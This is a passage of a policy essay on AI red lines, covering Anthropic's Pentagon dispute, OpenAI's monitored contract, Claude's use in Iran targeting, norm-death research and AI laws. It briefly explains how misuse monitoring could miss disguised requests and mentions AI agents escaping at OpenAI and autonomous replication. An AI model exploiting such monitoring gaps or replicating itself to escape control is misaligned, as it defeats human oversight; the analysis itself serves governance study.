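The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain therefore stands, as does Lin's ruling against the wider measures unless a higher court reverses it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with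 the executive in three major cases since 2018. A defence spending bill before Congress in July would have barred the government from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

Retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs in the Washington case. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs, in a personal capacity. Both companies had meanwhile reached their own terms with the Pentagon.

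### What rival companies agreed to

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. It says it has three red lines, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces, and two of them closely resemble Anthropic's. The main differences lie in the contract and in what each company can see:

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
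|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | No lethal autonomous warfare; no mass surveillance of Americans | No directing of autonomous weapons; no mass domestic surveillance; no high-stakes automated decisions |
| Main contract wording | Prohibits both uses, even if they are lawful | Permits "all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols |
| What the company can check | It cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude | It runs the model in the cloud, with its own monitoring software |

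OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that this arrangement lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, but there are also reasons to doubt OpenAI's claim.

Keeping the model in the cloud makes it harder to install on a drone, but a cloud model could still choose targets and send them to the drone. Monitoring software would catch a user who openly asked for help spying on a whole state. It would have more trouble with a request to match two lists of addresses, which could be for surveillance or for delivering mail. Government lawyers can stretch a definition very far when a president wants them to, as the torture memos showed. If OpenAI objected to something those lawyers had approved, the phrase "all lawful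 purposes" would favour the government.

OpenAI can at least look for violations, whereas Anthropic had stricter wording but no means of enforcing it. An effective safeguard would combine strict wording with a way to detect violations. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes that legally awkward, because software that can block a forbidden use can also deny the military a function it wants. By that standard, OpenAI's controls seem at least as risky as anything Anthropic had, and the practical difference is that OpenAI accepted the clause.

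Google and Elon Musk's company xAI also agreed to loosen their safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American. This gave Hegseth other suppliers, so a limit kept by only one company would do little to restrain him.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order to stop using Claude. The military still used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Claude runs inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir that grew out of the project Google's employees had protested against. It helps find targets, rank them and pair them with weapons.

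On the first day, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Nobody has shown that Claude was involved. US officials thought it unlikely that AI was to blame, according to Science Friday. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* reports a preliminary Pentagon finding that the United States was at fault and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The school shared a block with buildings used by the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's navy.

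Amodei told Bloomberg in June that this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies. He thought the military had kept to the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision". He also said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he cannot know the principle was followed without knowing what happened. Perhaps Amodei was relying on the military's general practice of having an officer approve each strike. That practice would support a reasonable guess about Minab, but it would not confirm what happened there.

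He had not redefined the limit. Anthropic's ban covered lethal autonomous warfare, and its terms had never barred Claude from targeting work. But few people who heard in February that Anthropic would not let Claude run autonomous weapons would have guessed that it was helping to select thousands of targets. The wording of the ban stayed the same while the permitted uses moved much closer to what it prohibited.

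### What a human decision requires

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April. If one officer had approved the first thousand without sleeping, that officer would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten officers would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets beforehand, and the number of people who reviewed them is not public, so the actual time per target could have been much longer. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute fears that human approval will become a "rubber stamp" as the process speeds up. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, also worries that a thousand targets may not be "the right targets".

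Officers can obey a rule that a human makes the final decision whether they review targets carefully or carelessly. Suppose an AI system recommends 10,000 targets and 2% of them are mistakes. Officers who catch nine in ten mistakes let 20 through, while officers who catch one in ten let 180 through.

The officer's decision means little unless they have time to examine the target, can refuse without harming their career, and have information that did not come through the system they are checking. If the preliminary finding about Minab is right, even a conscientious officer would have approved the strike after consulting the same outdated file, but a recent photograph of the playground might have stopped it.

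Outsiders could judge this fairly well from a few numbers, such as how many recommendations officers reject and how long they spend on each. A better test would be to plant known mistakes, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, in training exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. The Pentagon could run this test now, and congressional committees with security clearance could ask for the results. Anthropic could not run it because it sees neither the requests nor the strikes. It could have asked for such figures as a condition of its contract, though it is hard to imagine the Pentagon agreeing after February 2026.

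### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither the United States nor China will show the other how its officers use AI. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account of their meeting. The statement is narrow and has no means of verification. It also doesn't cover AI systems that might warn a president of incoming missiles, which could matter as much as who makes the decision to launch.

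Trump and Xi reportedly went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

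| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Using nuclear weapons | All military decisions made with AI |
| What it asks for | Human "control" | Human involvement, in Bessent's description |
| Evidence | A written sentence | An official's remark |
| Verification | None | None announced |

The later understanding covers far more but probably restrains less, because an officer who only glances at a screen is involved in a decision without controlling it. If either China or the United States used an AI system that selected and attacked targets by itself, the other country's diplomats would have no agreed text to cite against it.

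If Bessent described the talks correctly, his government accepted in principle something close to the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had insisted on, nine months after expelling the company over it. The two positions are compatible, because a government may want to make such a promise itself without letting a supplier impose it. But "all lawful uses" depends on American law, which an unwritten understanding with China does not change. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. Writing the Shenzhen understanding into that directive would give the understanding some force in at least one of the two countries, and give contractors a rule they could cite without claiming a veto of their own.

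## What makes a prohibition hold, and how AI red lines compare

A written rule on human control of weapons would restrain officers more than the spoken understanding from Shenzhen, but written rules fail too. Several treaties already banned torture when American lawyers found ways around the ban. Political scientists disagree about why some prohibitions last, and some doubt that norms die at all.

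### Whether norms die

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that unpunished violations destroy norms. A state breaks a rule, the others do not punish it, and more states follow. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's summary in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013), the norm is gone once nobody calls the new practice a violation. One of Panke and Petersohn's examples was the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare. In the 1930s the naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until its crew and passengers were safe. In the Second World War, German, British and American submarines all sank merchant ships without warning.

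In a later study, *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), Panke and Petersohn used six cases to examine why some challenged norms die while others only shrink. If the challengers are stronger than the defenders, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable the circumstances are. A precise norm dies when circumstances change, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in stable circumstances survives, but the challengers narrow the range of cases it covers.

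The usual advice is to make AI red lines precise, but the circumstances they apply to change constantly. A threshold tied to a particular test can be useless within a year. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" can last indefinitely, because a company can gradually weaken what the word means. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly worried that a more concrete red line becomes "more decoupled" from the danger it is meant to prevent. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

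In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reject almost entirely the idea that norms die. They re-examined the norms on mercenaries, submarines, torture and formal declarations of war, and concluded that these norms have become obsolete, changed form or given way to other norms, but that none has simply vanished. They argue that a norm can survive a great deal of non-compliance because it usually belongs to a larger body of rules that supports it, and that it dies only when the whole area of life it regulates disappears. They think other scholars are too quick to declare norms dead because those scholars study one norm at a time and measure its strength by compliance.

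Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the same norm. If a looser rule replaces a ban on torpedoing merchant ships, Percy and Sandholtz can say that the norm changed, while Panke and Petersohn can say that it died. Merchant sailors lose their protection either way. Incremental normalization is a kind of modification, so a norm can be resilient in Percy and Sandholtz's sense while the limit people relied on wears away. Their argument is also less reassuring for new limits than for old ones, because new limits have fewer other rules around them.

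Whether the torture ban has held depends on how we measure it. Percy and Sandholtz, like many scholars, count it among the norms that have survived. Blakeley and Price (2024), in *Regime of torture*, object that the United States still holds men at Guantánamo whom the CIA tortured, denies them healthcare and tries them before military commissions that fall far short of a fair trial. The Convention against Torture obliges governments to offer victims redress and to pursue those responsible. If those duties are part of the norm, the United States continued to violate it after the CIA closed its secret prisons.

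### Which disputes do the damage

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann pay more attention to what people argue about than to how often they break a rule. In a 2013 working paper, published as a journal article in 2020, they use the ban on commercial whaling to show how a fairly harmless dispute over how a norm applies can turn into a damaging one over whether it is valid.

The International Whaling Commission adopted its ban on commercial whaling in 1982. The United States threatened to block seafood imports from countries that ignored it, and by the end of the decade all commercial whaling had stopped. The ban exempted scientific research and indigenous communities that live partly on whales. For years the arguments were about those exemptions. The Makah, an indigenous people in the United States, wanted a quota although they had not been able to hunt for 70 years. Japan insisted that its large catch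 was research, but neither it nor the Makah questioned the ban itself.

That changed in the 1990s. Governments had justified the ban as a temporary measure because nobody knew how many whales were left. Scientists later found that some populations, such as minke whales, were not endangered, but anti-whaling countries blocked or delayed proposals to relax the ban. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006. Several Caribbean and African governments with little interest in whaling also came to oppose the ban, partly because they resented former colonial powers deciding what other people may eat.

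Deitelhoff and Zimmermann attribute this to the ban's defenders, who refused to compromise and whose sanctions and confrontations at sea turned a minor industry into a matter of national pride. The Commission also had no body that could settle disputes about what the ban meant, and it needed a three-quarters majority to change anything.

Yet violations did not spread much. Norway and Iceland caught 516 minke whales in 2012, and people in the whaling countries were eating less whale meat. Panke and Petersohn's theory would predict more violations. The most likely reason there were so few is that few people wanted whale meat, so the limited spread doesn't support any theory about arguments. Japan did leave the Commission in 2019 and resume commercial whaling in its own waters, so the doubts about the ban's validity eventually had consequences.

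Many AI limits rest on the same sort of temporary justification. A company holds a model back until its safeguards are ready, or because nobody can yet rule out a danger. Developers may accept this for a while. But if tests then suggest the danger is small and the limit's defenders refuse to reconsider it, developers may stop arguing about the tests and start opposing the limit itself. An AI red line therefore needs an accepted way to loosen it as well as a way to enforce it.

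Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes over how a norm applies when it is abstract, and when it requires an action instead of forbidding one. For example, the UN's "responsibility to protect", adopted in 2005, requires other states to step in when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. After a cyclone hit Myanmar in 2008 and the military rulers refused foreign aid, the French foreign minister argued that the norm applied. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute made it clear that the norm generally does not cover natural disasters. By the same reasoning, "do not publish these weights" should cause fewer disputes than "take adequate precautions".

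Different factors may push a dispute toward a norm's validity. Zimmermann and colleagues compared six norms and found that in the four recent cases, the factor was whether governments thought international institutions treated them fairly. In the two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the relative power of the challengers mattered. Panke and Petersohn give power a central role throughout. AI limits are exposed to both unequal power and perceived unfairness. The Pentagon had more power than Anthropic, and countries without leading AI companies may see a global limit as a way for others to stay ahead.

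Another disagreement is over whether openness helps or harms a norm. In Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), Charli Carpenter wondered whether activists were defeating their own purpose by pressing the Obama administration to state its policy on killing terrorism suspects. A government that openly claims the right to do something may hurt a norm more than one that does it and denies it. The same could be true of a company that announces it will no longer pause. Openness is probably still worth the risk for AI, because a hidden violation cannot provoke the reactions on which a norm depends, and outsiders already see very little of what AI companies do.

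### Seven conditions

This research and the three older prohibitions suggest seven conditions that help a prohibition to hold:

- A clear boundary. People can tell which side of the line an act falls on without a long argument, as they can with a nuclear explosion.
- Detectable violations. Others find out what happened, and soon enough to do something about it.
- Costly reactions. Somebody makes the violator pay a price. The United States did this to whaling countries in the 1980s, while the League of Nations barely did it to Italy over gas.
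- Legal embedding. The rule belongs to a body of law, with a court or agency that can interpret it. The whaling ban lacked such an agency.
- Defenders inside. People in the organization that the rule restrains believe in it and can object safely, like the military officers who fought the torture policy.
- Powerful support. The strongest actors want the rule, or at least do not attack it.
- Tolerable substitutes. Those who give up the forbidden act can get most of what they wanted in another way. An army without gas still has artillery.

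No prohibition needs all seven features. For example, the nuclear taboo has weak support in law, and the torture ban has a vague boundary. The table scores four AI limits from 0 (absent) to 2 (largely present).

| Condition | Autonomous replication | Open release of dangerous models | Military use without human control | Company promise to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundary | 1: copying is a definite act, but researchers define the ability differently | 1: publishing is a definite act, but nobody has agreed what is too dangerous | 0: a careful review and a quick glance both pass as a human decision | 1: stopping is easy to recognize, but the company judges when it must stop |
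| Detectable violations | 1: laboratory tests reveal the ability, but a quiet copy could escape notice | 2: anyone can see that the weights are online | 0: operations are secret, even from the supplier | 1: outsiders see releases but not training |
| Costly reactions | 1: OpenAI faced subpoenas after its agents escaped, but nobody has paid a price for replication itself | 0: Moonshot paid no known price for publishing Kimi K3 | 0: the government punished the company that kept the limit | 0: Anthropic drew criticism but no known penalty |
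| Legal embedding | 1: EU rules cover loss of control but set no threshold | 1: the EU can restrict a model's sale but cannot recall copies | 0: the EU's AI Act exempts military uses, and Pentagon contracts allow "any lawful use" | 1: EU rules forbid going ahead if the risk is unacceptable, by criteria the company writes |
| Defenders inside | 1: OpenAI's staff can halt a test after an alarm, but have no replication threshold to point to | 1: DeepSeek has an ethics committee made up of its own staff | 1: Anthropic's leaders refused to give way, but the Pentagon decides how to use a model | 1: safety staff and trustees can object, but Anthropic's own leaders dropped the promise |
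| Powerful support | 1: governments object to escapes, but Anthropic and OpenAI removed their triggers | 1: Anthropic wants compulsory tests, while many companies defend openness | 1: Washington and Beijing endorse human control, but the Pentagon rejects suppliers' limits | 0: each company waits for the others |
| Tolerable substitutes | 2: engineers can copy a model themselves when they need to | 1: a hosted model suits most users, but not those who need privacy | 1: people can approve each strike, but more slowly | 0: a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals |
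| Total out of 14 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

These scores are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could change many of them by a point. On the same scale, the chemical weapons ban would score about 11, with full marks for its boundary, legal embedding, powerful support and substitutes, and one point for each of the other criteria.

A high score means that a limit would be fairly easy to keep, whether or not anyone is keeping it. The limit on replication scores best, mainly because so few people want replication, yet it is the one that Anthropic and OpenAI dropped from their main thresholds. They would give up little by restoring it.

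Adding up points also hides how much the conditions depend on one another. Nobody can punish a violation that nobody detects, so the zero for detecting military violations nearly guarantees a zero for reactions. Publishing how often officers reject targets suggested by an AI system would probably improve both scores.

Reactions also depend on who breaks the rule. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathize with its defence against Russia. But exceptions for friends tend to spread. Some lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention over Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate", and Russia later cited their arguments to justify annexing Crimea.

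### What AI laws actually fix

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their limits by editing their own documents. A law can prevent that only if it sets the limit itself. Several of the new AI laws instead require a company to follow a policy that the company writes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. They may change the framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and nothing in the law forbade it. SB 53 still makes a published promise enforceable while it stands, and it stops a company from weakening the promise in secret.

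New York's legislature tried to go further with the RAISE Act, which, as passed in June 2025, would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, it too will mainly require companies to follow their own frameworks. New York gave up one of the few fixed limits on releasing a model that any legislature had passed, though this was not erosion because the ban had never taken effect.

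The European Union's AI Act sets fixed limits that no company can edit. It bans certain uses outright, including social scoring. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that bans also took effect on 2 December 2026 for AI systems that generate sexual content about people without their consent, or material showing child abuse.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but sets no threshold. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted with the Act in mind. Companies that sign the code divide each major risk into measurable levels of capability, including at least one that their model has not reached. They explain which levels they consider acceptable and add a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable.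 Otherwise they must add safeguards, and if necessary hold the model back or withdraw it, then assess it again.

Much as under SB 53, the company chooses the levels and can change them, with a note saying how and why. The difference is that the company must send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of every new version of its policy within five business days, and following the Code does not prove that it has obeyed the Act. The AI Office can therefore decide that a rewritten policy is inadequate. A company like Anthropic could still drop a promise to pause, but it might have to persuade a regulator that the result was safe enough.

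The Code also has a moving baseline. A company does not have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is reasonable because a thief gains little by stealing something weaker than what he can download. But whenever somebody publishes the weights of a stronger model, more closed models become exempt. The rule also compares capabilities in general terms, so a company might claim the exemption for a model that is weaker overall but better at biology.

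The EU has only just begun enforcing these rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

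The fine may be too small to deter a company on its own. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. If releasing a model three months early earns more than that, the company could pay the fine and still profit. Losing the European market would hurt it far more, so the power to restrict a model is a stronger deterrent than the fine.

The AI Office also has to know what companies are doing. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November, saying that the most demanding duties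 still depend on what companies declare about themselves and asking for the capacity to check those declarations.

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 16 September 2026, ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and many other organizations cited the summer's incidents in asking Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Several senators had proposals that week, including a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, but none was scheduled for a vote, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

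*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed bills that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

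| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | In force | A limit that companies cannot change |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | In force, with fines since August | The company's own criteria, which a regulator can reject |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company's own policy, which it can rewrite |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | The company's own policy, which it can rewrite |
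| FRONTIER Act | Pending | A regulator's power to block a model, without binding standards |
| MONITOR Act | Pending | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A regulator's power to block a model and to slow the growth of capabilities |
| Sanders's proposal | Pending | A ban on superintelligence |

The MONITOR Act would take the decision away from companies, but it would not guarantee a stable limit, because officials can also relax their standards. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If so, a later president would find it harder to abandon that approach, which would still be a gain.

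Whether any bill passes depends partly on the companies. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticizes the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. Anthropic had said for years that it could not slow down alone and wanted regulation, so supporting a strong bill would be the most convincing evidence that it meant this. The November elections may have mattered more. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres.

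Elsewhere, the law rarely addresses what models can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions mostly regulate how people use AI, whereas the international debate on red lines is largely about dangerous capabilities. Treaty negotiators would therefore have the least national practice to build on in the areas with the most potential for harm.

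### How far the comparison with weapons goes

Nearly everything political scientists know about lasting prohibitions comes from fields other than AI, above all weapons, and the differences between AI and weapons mostly make a prohibition on AI harder to keep. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compared AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and judged AI's prospects worse on most.

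Private companies build the most advanced AI, and Chesterman points out that a few of them decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. The older prohibitions mostly bound governments, which could sign treaties on their own behalf. Private ownership makes a limit harder to negotiate, but a government that wants one has many ways to impose it. Governments control markets, infrastructure and the supply of advanced chips, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors into privately owned plants.

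A more basic difference is that an AI model is a file that can be copied, while shells are objects that inspectors can count and watch workers destroy. Much of the research on AI arms control has therefore shifted to hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, describes proposals to control advanced chips much as governments control the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb. Chips are physical and few companies can make them, so these controls could limit who trains the largest models. They would do much less about a published model that runs on ordinary rented machines.

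AI also changes faster than weapons did, which makes it harder for rivals to trust one another. Suppose two companies agree to hold back. Each earns 3 units a month while both keep the agreement, 5 if it secretly cheats while the other keeps it, and 1 once both are racing. The other company discovers the cheating after *k* months, which ends the agreement for good. Let *δ* be the value a company puts on next month's earnings relative to this month's. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. Cheating is worth (5 − 4*δ*ᵏ)/(1 − *δ*), because the company earns 5 for *k* months and 1 after that. A company therefore has no reason to cheat as long as *δ*ᵏ is at least one half.

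If *δ* is 0.9, the agreement holds when each company can detect cheating within six months. If *δ* is 0.7, they must detect it within one month. Rapid progress lowers *δ* because a lead gained now may decide who wins, which makes later earnings count for less. Hidden training raises *k*. Fast and secret development can therefore break an agreement that would have survived between equally honest rivals whose development was slower and more visible.

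AI's commercial value is a further obstacle, because businesses want the same abilities that make a model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software. Poison gas was never worth much to anyone outside an army. The chemical weapons ban offers a partial answer, since it restricts chemicals according to their purpose. Governments can ban uses of AI in the same way, as the twenty middle powers mostly do. But a ban on uses only helps if somebody can stop the user in time, which may not be possible with an engineered virus.

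People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and even experts who have read the same evidence reach very different conclusions. Photographs of Hiroshima left little doubt about what the bomb could do, but there is no shared memory of a comparable AI disaster.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because we can learn as much from failures as from successes. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the studies Hatz reviews attributes this to a belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better two decades later, once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. An AI limit that freezes the current leader's advantage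 would face the same objection the Soviet Union raised, which was similar to the Caribbean and African objection to the whaling ban.

### Whether a norm can form before a disaster

Chesterman thinks major changes in global institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second, and the horror of gas in the trenches did much to create the chemical weapons taboo. By this reasoning, AI red lines will stay weak until there is a disaster.

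He acknowledges that governments sometimes act quickly, citing the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Two years earlier, scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a frightening warning without mass casualties. Industry could replace most of the chemicals at a bearable cost. Climate change has better-known dangers and a clear scientific consensus, but fossil fuels are much harder to replace, and governments have done far less. A visible warning may be enough to make governments act before a disaster if good substitutes exist.

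Governments have also banned a weapon before any army used it widely. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban's boundary was fairly clear, and armies gave up little because they had many other ways to disable an enemy. The Hague ban on gas shells also came before the weapon, but it collapsed in 1915. Governments can easily agree to ban a weapon that nobody wants yet, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ban will hold once demand appears.

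A ban on AI self-replication is the limit most like the ban on blinding lasers, because hardly anyone would lose by giving up self-replication. A limit on open release looks more like the Montreal Protocol, because hosted models are a substitute for open ones, though an imperfect one, and the growing hacking ability of open models has been a warning of sorts. A pause in AI development looks more like efforts to limit climate change, with the added problem that experts disagree about the danger.

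Warnings have already had some effect. Within five months of the Hugging Face attack, the European Commission had questioned the companies involved and members of Congress had written stronger bills than any before, even though no one had died. But people may conclude from an incident without deaths that AI accidents are survivable, as NASA did from each damaged seal. The attention that follows a scare also fades. Hatz describes the years from 1944 to 1951 as a period when leaders seriously discussed giving up control of nuclear weapons, before the Cold War ended those discussions. If the bills of December 2026 are still pending in two years, that will be a sign that the chance to enact them has passed.

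A disaster might not strengthen the limits either. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and American officials responded by loosening the rules on torture and assassination because they blamed the enemy, not their own weapons. After a terrorist attack planned with AI, some governments would want to ban the models that made it possible, and others would want their own AI developers to move faster.
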